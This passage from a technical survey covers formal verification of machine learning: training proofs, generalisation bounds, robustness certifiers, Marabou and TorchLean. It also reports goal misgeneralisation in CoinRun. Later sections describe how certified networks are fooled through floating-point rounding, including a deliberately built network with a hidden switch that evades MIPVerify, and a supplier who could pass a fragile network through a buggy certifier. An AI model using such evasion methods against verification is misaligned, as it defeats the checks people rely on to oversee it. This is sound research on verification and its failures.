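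These conditions exclude much of practical reinforcement learning. If a robot can wreck itself and nobody repairs it, the process cannot leave the wrecked state, so the theorem does not apply. If somebody repairs it, the theorem still requires the robot to keep trying the action that wrecked it. The theorem also does not give a number of steps after which the estimates are good enough, and real training always stops. In practice, programs usually change their policy as they learn. Zhang expects that proofs about such programs, and about the policy gradient methods that developers use to train language models, will require major changes to the framework.

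A table with a number for every state-action pair is also impractical for large problems. Zhang's other theorem covers linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features of the state. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pen-and-paper analysis, gives convergence rates for Q-learning with weighted sums of this kind but leaves nonlinear approximations, including neural networks, for future work.

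### Bounds on the error on new data

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Suppose first that somebody chooses a network without looking at the data and then measures its error on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds the measured error by more than ε is at most e^(−2ε²n). Training does look at the data, however, and favours networks that happen to do well on those particular examples. To allow for this, the bound adds up the probabilities for every network that training could have returned. If H is the set of these networks and |H| is their number, the total is |H| · e^(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

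> true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

H is finite because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. A network with 1,000 two-bit parameters has 2,000 bits, so there are 2^2000 such networks and ln|H| is about 1,386. With 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, we add ln(1/δ), which is about 3, and divide by 120,000 to get 0.0116, whose square root is about 0.11. If the network gets 5% of its training examples wrong, its true error is at most about 16%.

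For a network with 100,000 sixteen-bit parameters, ln|H| is about 1.1 million, and the bound adds about 3 to the training error. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless. Reducing the added term to 0.11 would take about 48 million examples, even though this network is very small by current standards.

*Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) proves this bound in Coq as part of the MLCert system and applies it to networks trained with TensorFlow. Each network had one hidden layer of 10 units and learned to recognise digits from 240,000 images, with another 40,000 held out for testing.

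| Bits per parameter | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy guaranteed from training images | Accuracy guaranteed from test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5% | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 16 | 95.8% | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |

The sixteen-bit network is more accurate but has a weaker guarantee from its training images, because it comes from a much larger set of possible networks. The guarantees from test images are much stronger because training did not use those images, so the term ln|H| drops out. Bagnall and Stewart still see a use for bounds from training data when there are too few examples to set some aside for testing. A test set also loses its independence if researchers repeatedly use its results to choose models.

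MLCert's theorem treats training as an arbitrary function from data to parameters, so a bug in TensorFlow could make a network less accurate but could not invalidate the generalisation bound. In this respect, a generalisation bound is closer to a safety guarantee than a proof of correct gradients is, because it concerns the function that training produced. MLCert assumes two textbook inequalities and basic facts about floating-point numbers without proof.

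Other work in Lean covers infinite sets of functions, for which ln|H| has no finite value. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) covers rules that compare a single number with a threshold. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) formalises bounds that replace the count of functions with a measure of how well they can fit random labels. Checking the proofs by machine makes these bounds more certain but does not tighten them, so they too are useless when a neural network can fit random labels perfectly, as large ones often can.

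*Bound to Disagree* (2026) proposes a way around this problem. According to the paper, bounds for deep networks are typically useless, impossible to compute or restricted to certain kinds of model. Its method instead trains a second, simpler model with a tight bound and measures how often that model disagrees with the large network on unlabelled data. Whenever the large network is wrong, either the simple model is wrong too or the two disagree. If the simple model is wrong at most 8% of the time and they disagree at most 3% of the time, the large network is wrong at most 11% of the time. This works only if a simple model can imitate the large one closely.

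Some certificates guarantee less than their name suggests. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) presents a scheme in which a model's provider proves the value of a number computed from the parameters and the training data. Low values count as evidence that the model generalises. The paper states that the certificate verifies the number but not its connection to the model's real error, so customers still have to rely on experiments for that connection.

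### When use differs from the training data

Even a tight bound assumes that the training examples are independent draws from some distribution and that the inputs the system receives in use come from the same one. "True error" means the average error over that distribution. A pedestrian detector trained on daytime images might have a proved error of at most 1% and yet miss 40% of pedestrians at night. The theorem would still be correct, because the average doesn't include night-time images.

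Bagnall and Stewart list this kind of shift among the limits of their guarantee, along with attackers who tamper with the training data or the sampling. Stewart (2017) warns, in the slides for the talk *Certified Multiplicative Weights Update or Verified Learning Without Regret*, that practitioners often wrongly assume that a test set accurately represents inputs in the field.

Average error can also be low despite rare, serious failures when the distribution stays the same. If one image in a thousand shows a child running into the road, missing every such child adds only 0.1 percentage points to a detector's error. An engineer could state a separate bound for these images, but would need enough of them to make the bound tight.

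### A loss that matches a constraint

Engineers can also build a requirement into the loss itself. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, did this in Isabelle for the paths of moving objects such as robots. They write requirements in a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and evaluate them on a trace, which is a finite list of measurements at successive times. Because training needs a number to reduce, they translate each requirement into a loss:

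- "a is at most b" becomes the amount by which a exceeds b, or 0 if it does not.
- "And" becomes the larger of two losses, and "or" the smaller.
- "Always" becomes the largest loss at any time, and "eventually" the smallest.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.1 from some point, and its distances at three successive times are 0.3, 0.08 and 0.2. The losses are 0, 0.02 and 0, so the loss for "always" is 0.02.

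An ordinary maximum has a sharp corner where its two arguments are equal, and there it has no derivative. Chevallier and colleagues therefore use a smooth version with a smoothing factor s:

> s · ln( e^(a/s) + e^(b/s) )

This approaches the ordinary maximum as s shrinks to 0. Their main theorem is that, for any requirement and any trace, the loss tends to 0 as s tends to 0 if and only if the trace meets the requirement. They also proved that their formula for the derivative of the loss is correct, and generated code for the loss and its derivative that PyTorch calls during training.

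In Chevallier and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to imitate a demonstrated path while also meeting a requirement. When the path had to avoid a disk of radius 0.1, the constraint loss ended at 0.0263 instead of 0. Smoothing could explain most of this. With s = 0.005 and 100 points, a path that stayed well clear of the disk would have a loss of 0.005 × ln 101, or about 0.023. But a path with one point 0.0225 inside the disk and the rest well clear would have a loss of 0.0263, so we can't tell from the reported loss alone whether the path met the requirement. Chevallier and colleagues judged this from plots. They acknowledge that slight violations may happen, because the imitation loss pulls the path back towards the demonstration.

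The theorem relates the loss on a trace to whether that trace meets the requirement. It does not show that training will reduce the loss. A different starting point also gives a different trace with its own loss, so a low loss on every training example does not prove that the next path will avoid the disk. With s set to 0, however, the loss is 0 exactly when the requirement holds, so an engineer could use the verified function to check each new path before the robot follows it. Because this method checks answers, it would work equally well for a badly trained network.

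### High scores and missed goals

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model remains competent in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its designers intended.

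The reward function in CoinRun was correct, and the agent learned to earn high reward in training. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so "reach the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. Any theorem about maximising reward on those levels would have applied equally to both strategies, and correct gradients could have led to either. A tight generalisation bound would have covered new levels with the coin in the same place, where both strategies succeed. Every theorem about the training procedure could therefore have held even though the agent ran past the coin when it was placed elsewhere.

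Even when the situation doesn't change, training can miss the designer's intention if the formal requirement is too weak. Chevallier and colleagues found an example in a simple experiment without a neural network. The program adjusted a path of 50 points from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with only the endpoints fixed, so that every point would be at least 0.1 from (0.4, 0.4). The path sped up and crossed the forbidden disk around (0.4, 0.4) in a single time step, so a real robot following it would have gone through the disk. But none of the path's points lay inside the disk, so the requirement held on the trace, and an unsmoothed loss would correctly have been 0.

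Chevallier and colleagues then limited the acceleration and capped the speed at 0.15 per time step, and the path made a wide arc around the disk. The new requirement still has a small gap, because a straight step of length 0.15 between two points on the disk's edge can pass 0.034 inside it. Requiring every point to stay 0.125 from the centre would close the gap, provided the robot moves in straight lines between points. A mistake like this is easy to correct in the specification once somebody notices it. CoinRun is a harder case, because its designers would have had to foresee which features of the training levels the agent might mistake for the goal.

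### What the theorems do remove

Theorems about training are still useful, because programming errors and faulty mathematics do cause failures. When Selsam and colleagues wrote a faster version of their gradient code, they made two mistakes in a short, simple part of it, and the proof exposed both. Chevallier and colleagues report that an earlier, unverified system for training with temporal logic did not fully work on finite traces, and that its code differed from the published mathematics.

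Published proofs about learning algorithms contain errors too. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper on reinforcement learning in which a major result was entirely wrong, according to a later erratum, and a standard textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first. Expert review missed these errors, which makes them better evidence for formal proof than the two bugs in Certigrad. Ordinary tests might have caught those bugs. But Zhang does not show that either error in the published proofs led anyone to build a faulty system, and a learning algorithm can work well in practice even if its published convergence proof is wrong.

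Developers may get much of the benefit of a proof before they finish it. Selsam and colleagues completed their main argument while many of its lemmas were still unproved. Proving those lemmas revealed some missing conditions but no further bugs in the code.

Such proofs may be most useful in practice for diagnosis. When a network behaves badly, the cause may be the data, the objective, the choice of model or the code. A team that has proved its gradient code and loss function correct can largely rule out mistakes there and spend its time on the other causes. In CoinRun, that would have meant examining the training levels, where the coin was always in the same place.

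## Proofs about a particular trained network

After training, a network's parameters are fixed, so the network is a function with an exact definition. A theorem about that function needs no assumptions about convergence or where the training data came from. It holds even if the training code had bugs, because it concerns the parameters that training produced.

The user still has to state the property to be proved. Most proofs about trained networks cover a narrow property, which is that a small change to an input does not change the network's answer.

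### Local robustness

Neural networks can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Suppose that a network N gives every class a score and chooses the class with the highest one. N is locally robust at an input x₀ with radius ε if:

> for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, N chooses the same class for x as for x₀.

The meaning of a robustness radius depends on how the user measures distance. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest change to any single coordinate, so every pixel may change by up to ε at once. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses Euclidean distance. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 0.3 allows one pixel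 to change by 0.3, or all 784 to change by about 0.01 each.

The definition of robustness does not require the chosen class to be right, so a network that labels every image a wolf is robust everywhere. Tobler and colleagues point out that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere, because its answer has to change from one class to another somewhere. Researchers therefore prove robustness at particular inputs, and often report how many test inputs a network classifies correctly and robustly.

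### Interval bounds through a small network

A proof of local robustness has to cover every input within the radius. Interval bounds do this by calculating a range for each unit of the network instead of a single value. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

> h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
>
> h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
>
> y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network classifies an input as "dog" if y is positive and as "wolf" otherwise. At the input (1, 0.5), the hidden units are 1.5 and 0.5, so y is 1 and the classification is "dog". The table shows the ranges when each input may change by up to 0.2 or 0.3.

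| Quantity | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| h₁ | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| h₂ | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 1.1 |
| y | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 2.1 |

At radius 0.2, y is at least 0.2, so a few additions and subtractions prove that the answer stays "dog" for infinitely many inputs. At radius 0.3, the computed range of y includes negative numbers, so the method proves nothing, even though the network is still robust there because y never falls below 0.4. The computed lower bound of −0.2 comes from subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁. The smallest h₁ requires x₁ to be 0.7 and the largest h₂ requires it to be 1.3, but x₁ cannot have both values at once. Intervals lose such connections between units, and the loss accumulates from layer to layer.

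A family of methods called CROWN keeps the connection by bounding each unit with a linear function of the inputs. At radius 0.3, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. For h₂, the straight line from (−0.1, 0) to (1.1, 1.1) lies on or above the graph of ReLU throughout the range, which gives h₂ ≤ (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Therefore:

> y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) = (x₁ + 23x₂ − 1.1)/12

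The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it is 0.35. This proves the property that interval bounds did not prove.

If linear bounds are also too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases by the sign of a ReLU's input. If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If it is negative, then h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. Splitting gives the exact answer here, but a network with n undecided units can require 2ⁿ cases. Branch-and-bound verifiers therefore calculate approximate bounds first and split only the cases that those bounds do not settle.

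Ren and colleagues speed up this search by splitting on several units at once. Bounds nearly always improve with each split, so their program can jump ahead to a case with many splits and search backwards for the earliest case that the bounds settle. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30% compared with existing tools, but the worst case is still exponential.

### Defining the network inside the prover

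The most direct way to use an interactive prover is to define the network in it and prove the property there. Achim Brucker and Amy Stell did this in 2023 with tools that import trained models into Isabelle/HOL. *TorchLean* cites their work as an earlier example of proving safety and correctness properties of networks. For the small network above, the user would define y and state that it is positive whenever x₁ is between 0.7 and 1.3 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Isabelle's kernel would then check the proof.

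This approach requires trusting little besides the prover's kernel and the program that imports the network. The theorem is about whatever parameters the prover receives, so an import program that swapped two layers or dropped a weight would lead to a valid theorem about a different network. Leo Gummersbach, Kim Völlinger and Andrei Aleksandrov published a verified converter for Coq in 2025 to prevent such errors.

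The main drawback is that the work grows with the size of the network and must be redone for each new one. If the kernel has to check every multiplication, a network with 200,000 weights needs hundreds of thousands of steps for a single bound. Running generated code instead is much faster, but it adds the code generator and compiler to the trusted base.

### Proving a certifier once

Tobler and colleagues proved a certifier correct and then ran it on several networks. They used Dafny, an automatic program verifier that has no small kernel and relies on a solver to discharge each proof obligation.

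Their certifier limits how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change as the input moves. Suppose that class j has the highest score at x₀. For every other class i, the certifier calculates a number L, called a Lipschitz bound, such that moving the input by a distance d changes the gap between the scores of j and i by at most L · d. It accepts the answer if, for every i:

> score of j − score of i > ε · L

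No change within the radius can then close the gap. The certifier finds L by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance. ReLU cannot move two points further apart, so it can be left out of the product.

In the small network, y serves as the gap. The first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), which stretches every distance by √2. Subtracting h₂ from h₁ can stretch a distance by another √2, so L is 2. Since y is 1 at (1, 0.5), the certifier could accept any Euclidean radius below 0.5. This is the best possible result, because y reaches 0 at (1, 0), exactly 0.5 away. In deeper networks, the product of the layers' bounds usually overestimates the total stretch, since there may be no single input change that every layer stretches by its maximum. Tobler and colleagues therefore trained their networks with a method by Klas Leino and colleagues that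 keeps the Lipschitz bounds small.

Leino and colleagues had also written a certifier, without a machine-checked proof. It estimates each layer's largest stretch with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early, the estimate is too small and the certifier may accept an answer that is not robust. Tobler and colleagues replaced the power method with Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. Stopping early can then make the certifier reject a robust answer, but it cannot make it accept one that is not robust. For the first layer of the small network, Gram iteration gives 2, then 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, approaching √2, or about 1.41.

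They also found two bugs in the older certifier, besides a flaw caused by rounding:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a tiny constant, which made the estimates too low for layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary network for recognising digits and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The certifier then reported that the network classified 98.42% of 10,000 test images correctly and robustly at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images that it had called robust.
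- If all the scores were equal, the certifier accepted the answer for any radius, even though such an input lies exactly where the answer changes. Somebody who knows the network's weights can search for inputs like this.

The first bug would let a dishonest supplier publish a fragile network that passes the certifier. A user who tested only accuracy would not notice the change, because the altered network gives the same answers as the original.

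Tobler and colleagues tested their verified certifier on a laptop, using three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion MNIST), and colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The times in the table are for computing the Lipschitz bounds, which the certifier does once per network. Each answer then takes about 8 milliseconds to certify, whatever the size of the network.

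| Images | Hidden layers | Hidden units | Accuracy | Radius | Time for bounds | Certified robust | Correct and certified robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 1,024 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST | 12 | 1,664 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 1,536 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 35.95% |

The proven certifier is almost as precise as the older one, which accepted at most 0.3 percentage points more answers on the same networks. For the digits, attacks succeeded on enough images to show that at most 97.46% could be robust, so the certified 95.74% is close to the true figure.

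The restrictions on the network reduce certified accuracy more. The certifier handles only fully connected layers with ReLU and no bias terms. The best unverified result for CIFAR-10 at the same radius comes from a more advanced kind of network, with 78.1% of images classified correctly and certified robust, more than twice the figure in the table.

Users have to trust Dafny, its compiler, and several mathematical facts that Tobler and colleagues assumed without proof, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two facts about matrix norms. These are standard results, so assuming them adds little risk. A larger gap is that the theorem describes a network that calculates exactly, whereas the real network rounds its numbers.

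### Checking Marabou's certificates

Marabou, an established verifier for neural networks, can check any property that sets limits on a network's inputs and outputs. It searches for a counterexample, meaning a permitted input that leads to a forbidden output. Running the network on a counterexample is enough to confirm it, but a report that none exists needs separate evidence.

For the small network at radius 0.3, the forbidden outputs are those with y ≤ 0. If z₁ and z₂ stand for the inputs to the two ReLUs, Marabou has to solve:

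> x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
>
> x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0
>
> h₁ − h₂ − y = 0

Since z₁ is always positive, h₁ = z₁. If z₂ is at least 0, then h₂ = z₂, and multiplying the three equations by 1, −1 and 1 and adding them gives 2x₂ − y = 0. But x₂ is at least 0.2 and y is at most 0, so the left-hand side is at least 0.4, which is a contradiction. Otherwise, h₂ = 0, and the multipliers 1, 0 and 1 give x₁ + x₂ − y = 0, which is also a contradiction because the left-hand side is at least 0.9.

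The certificate consists of the two cases and the three multipliers for each. Finding suitable multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and a comparison. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution. For a large network, the certificate is a tree of cases with a list of multipliers at every leaf.

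*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how Marabou came to produce these certificates, along with a simple unverified checker. The checker rejected 77 leaves because the multipliers did not lead to a contradiction, probably due to numerical errors in Marabou. A rejection shows that Marabou's verdict lacked a valid proof, though the verdict may still have been correct.

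This checker was a C++ program subject to rounding. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) replaced it with one that uses exact arithmetic, written in Imandra, an industrial prover that combines automatic proof with guidance from the user. They proved that if the multipliers produce a contradiction, the equations and bounds have no solution, and they linked this result to the question about the network. An earlier paper, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), explains that Imandra can export the checker as an OCaml program, which runs faster than it would inside the prover and keeps the exact arithmetic.

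The proof covers the core of the checker but not yet the whole program. Desmartin and colleagues also proved some facts about how the checker handles bounds and cases. Users still have to trust Imandra, as well as the code that reads the certificate and any simplification of the problem that Marabou makes before it starts recording its proof. Desmartin and colleagues found that the new checker is more reliable than the C++ version but scales less well, and they expect better data structures to recover some of the lost scalability.

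This approach doesn't require the network to be trained in a special way. But each certificate applies to only one question about one network, so certifying 10,000 images takes 10,000 separate searches and checks. Tobler and colleagues' certifier instead reuses the same Lipschitz bounds for every image.

### One definition for running and verifying

In the usual workflow, developers train a network in PyTorch, export it to ONNX, a standard file format, and give that file to a verifier. *TorchLean* describes a shared graph that removes most of these translations. Each node specifies an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and the shape of its result. Lean can evaluate the same graph with exact real numbers for proofs, with floating-point numbers for execution, or with intervals or linear functions for bounds.

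The framework's main theorems all concern this graph:

- **Translation.** For a restricted kind of program, the graph computes the same result as the program the user wrote. The theorem does not yet cover every program that a user could write in TorchLean.
- **Differentiation.** The standard method for calculating gradients, backpropagation, returns the true derivative of the function that the graph defines, provided that each operation's own derivative rule is correct.
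- **Interval bounds.** If the inputs lie in their stated ranges, and each node's range follows from its predecessors' ranges by the rule for its operation, then every node's value lies in its range. The proof goes through the nodes in order, and it covers a limited set of operations.

A bug in padding or data shape can still make the network wrong. But training, execution and verification then all use the same wrong network, and tests may expose the error.

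TorchLean can calculate interval and linear bounds itself or check those of an outside program. The outside program's certificate lists an interval and two linear bounds for every node, along with the slope of the lower bound for each undecided ReLU. In the small network, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z), and the best α depends on the property. Finding good slopes takes an optimisation that TorchLean does not try to verify. Lean recalculates the bounds at each node with the given slopes and rejects the certificate if the results do not match the listed bounds. If the certificate claims that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, Lean checks the claim against the interval for that input. If the certificate splits the problem into cases, the checker has to confirm that the cases cover the whole input region.

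The most informative experiment uses 30 robustness-style problems about networks that classify MNIST digits, taken from the format of an annual competition:

| Program | Bounds | Problems proved safe | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | Linear | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | Linear, with slopes from an outside program | 6 | 14.21 s |
| Outside program on a CPU | Linear, optimised | 13 | 8.39 s |
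| Outside program on a GPU | Linear, optimised | 13 | 7.67 s |

Interval bounds were too loose to prove any of the 30 problems. Good slopes saved time but did not let Lean prove any more problems, so Lean would need better intermediate bounds or case splits to match the outside program. That program's 13 results do not count as checked until Lean has replayed their certificates.

A second experiment is larger but much easier. Its classifier for digits of 8 × 8 pixels has no hidden layer, only 64 inputs and 10 scores. The classifier got 349 of 360 test digits right, and Lean certified 318 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in each input, taking 0.032 milliseconds per digit on average. *TorchLean* also includes bounds on how far a network's output departs from a physical equation it is meant to satisfy, and an example with a neural controller.

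*TorchLean* calls the first three rows of the table Lean-verified, but the checker ran with Lean's built-in floating-point numbers for speed, and the kernel cannot reason about operations on those numbers. A "safe" verdict is therefore the output of a program whose method has a partial soundness proof, not a theorem the kernel has accepted. The user also has to trust the Python script that converts the competition's files into a form Lean can read. If a network runs on a GPU, the proofs also don't cover the GPU code or the match between Lean's model of floating-point arithmetic and the hardware.

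*TorchLean* discloses most of these gaps in a table that marks each component as proved, checked or assumed. Its current verification results are modest compared with those of specialised tools, so it is best seen as a framework that could combine such results.

### The size of the networks

Verifiers without machine-checked proofs can handle more than these prover-based tools, and researchers compare them at an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The organisers ran all the tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to commit to their settings before they saw the final problems.

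Small image classifiers still dominate research on new methods. Ren and colleagues' 2026 experiments used 500 problems about five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Tobler and colleagues' largest network has about 1.8 million weights, while large language models have billions. Tobler and colleagues' certifier shows that the number of weights is not a fixed limit, because the computation it needs depends on multiplying matrices rather than splitting cases. But it took 19 hours on that network, and it relies on training that considerably reduces accuracy on harder images.

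Language models also use a different architecture, the transformer, in which each position in a text combines information from other positions through an operation called attention. Attention multiplies calculated values by each other and applies exponentials, so a verifier cannot split it into a finite number of linear cases the way it can with ReLU.

*TorchLean* includes theorems about FlashAttention, which calculates a transformer's attention in blocks to use memory more efficiently. The theorems state that implementations of this type give the same result as the ordinary formula, but they concern mathematical descriptions and not the GPU code itself. *TorchLean* also specifies the mask that stops a position from using later words, and provides tests for bugs that would leak information from those words. A faulty mask can make a model look better in training than it will be in use. These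 are all properties of the architecture and do not restrict what a trained model writes.

### No formal definition of a harmless answer

Even if a verifier could handle a language model with billions of parameters, its user would have to tell it what to prove. A natural attempt would be:

> For every prompt p and every answer a that the model can give to p, a is harmless.

The last three words need a definition that a program can apply to any text, and no accepted one exists. A list of forbidden words would reject a chemistry lesson and accept a dangerous recipe written in plain language. Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on who asks, what they already know and what they do next, none of which appears in the text. For example, "Bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas" is useful advice to someone cleaning a kitchen, but it could also help someone who wants to hurt people.

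Local robustness avoids this problem for images because it compares a network's output on one input with its output on a nearby input, so the user never has to define a dog. This is harder to apply to language, where small changes can reverse the meaning. "This medicine is safe for children" and "This medicine is not safe for children" differ by one word, and a model that treated them alike would be dangerous. Two requests for the same harmful instructions, on the other hand, may share almost no words. One could prove that a classifier's output stays the same when certain words are replaced with listed synonyms, but the proof would cover only those synonyms.

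The statement above also has the same weakness as the first specification of a sorting function, because a model that always returns an empty answer satisfies it. Ruling this out requires a second condition, that the model helps with legitimate requests, which is just as hard to define. Language models also usually choose their words at random from a calculated distribution, so almost any text has a tiny chance of appearing. A realistic theorem would have to limit the probability of a harmful answer, and somebody would have to decide what limit is acceptable.

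Another option is to train a second model to label answers as harmful or harmless, and to prove that the language model never gives an answer that the second model labels harmful. This would be an exact statement, since the second model is a fixed function. But it would allow every harmful answer that the second model mislabels as harmless, and training the language model to satisfy it would encourage such answers. The people who label examples for the second model also disagree about difficult cases, so its definition of harm depends on whose labels its developers used.

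## Tests of verified networks as they actually run

Most robustness certificates, like those of Tobler and colleagues, assume exact arithmetic, but the running program rounds its calculations, so its scores differ slightly from those in the proof. Since 2020, several groups have searched for inputs on which networks certified as robust by a verifier break the guarantee when run. They found such inputs, but only for starting images chosen at the edge of what a verifier accepts, at very small radii, or in networks built to fail.

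### How the order of a sum can change an answer

Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch normally use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, because that is the nearest number available, and the order of a sum starts to matter:

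> (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0
>
> 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

Suppose a network's score for "dog" is this sum and its score for "wolf" is 0.5. A program that adds from left to right outputs "wolf", while one that subtracts first outputs "dog". The exact sum is 1, so a proof about real numbers correctly describes only the second program.

Such large numbers are unusual in trained networks. For scores around 10, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about a millionth apart, so rounding changes an answer only when the two best scores almost tie. But a certificate covers every input within its radius, including those where the scores come closest. In the small network from the previous section, the gap between "dog" and "wolf" is 1 at the input (1, 0.5) and shrinks by at most twice the distance moved. At radius 0.3, a gap of at least 0.4 remains, far more than rounding could remove.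 At radius 0.4999999, the certifier can guarantee a gap of only 0.0000002, which rounding could remove.

The person who verifies a network often does not know the order in which it will add numbers. Ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways, and fast methods for large layers rearrange the arithmetic further. According to *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the results of neural networks, the same network can give different results from run to run because the software merges operations and divides sums among processors differently. File formats for exchanging networks, such as ONNX, also leave out implementation details that a verifier would need, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

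### Certified images that a program misclassified

Jia and Rinard (2020) carried out an early systematic test in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained two small networks, one on MNIST's digits and one on CIFAR-10's photographs, with a method that makes networks more robust. They then checked the networks with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which should either prove a property or find a counterexample. MIPVerify certified that 94.63% of the digits would still be classified correctly if every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the photographs, with a limit of 2/255, the figure was 44.73%.

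Jia and Rinard picked 32 certified images from each set and dimmed them until MIPVerify only just certified them. They then searched within the permitted distance of each dimmed image for another image that the running program would classify differently. They repeated this search with each of five ways PyTorch can compute a convolution, a layer that applies the same weights to every patch of an image. The table shows how often they succeeded.

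| How the program computed convolutions | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, and 32 of those successes involved the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately. In 18 cases, Jia and Rinard hardly had to search, because the program already misclassified an image that MIPVerify had returned as a near miss.

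These were ordinary networks with unaltered weights, but Jia and Rinard had dimmed each starting image to the point where the verifier only just accepted it. The 82 cases therefore refute the claim that the verifier covers every input, although the failure rate of one quarter is not an estimate of how often a certificate fails for a typical photograph.

One remedy is to leave a margin, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Looser verifiers leave a margin by accident. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, so it avoided MIPVerify's false certifications of those. Jia and Rinard reject a margin chosen by guesswork because rounding errors can be much larger in some networks than in others. To demonstrate this, they built a network that CROWN certified but that could be made to misclassify inputs when run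 by any of the five programs. CROWN merges some layers before it calculates, so its arithmetic differs from that of the running program.

They see more promise in quantised networks, which restrict weights and intermediate values to multiples of a fixed step. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is never more than 0.004, then a computed value of 0.374 must stand for 0.37, and rounding to the nearest multiple recovers it exactly. Integer arithmetic is also exact, provided no result is too large for the format. With 32-bit integers, the sum of 1, 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 is 1 in any order. The verifier and the program can then agree exactly. Complete verifiers already existed in 2020 for binarised networks, an extreme form in which each value can be only one of two numbers. But the developer has to accept a coarser network, and at the time researchers had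 studied the robust training of such networks much less.

### A hidden switch in a verified network

An attacker who supplies the network itself can do far more damage. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents a network that exploits the effect in the sum above. One of its units adds a small number to two huge ones that cancel. The running program adds them in an order that preserves the small number. The solvers MIPVerify uses rearrange the arithmetic and lose the small number, so the verifier treats this unit as always off.

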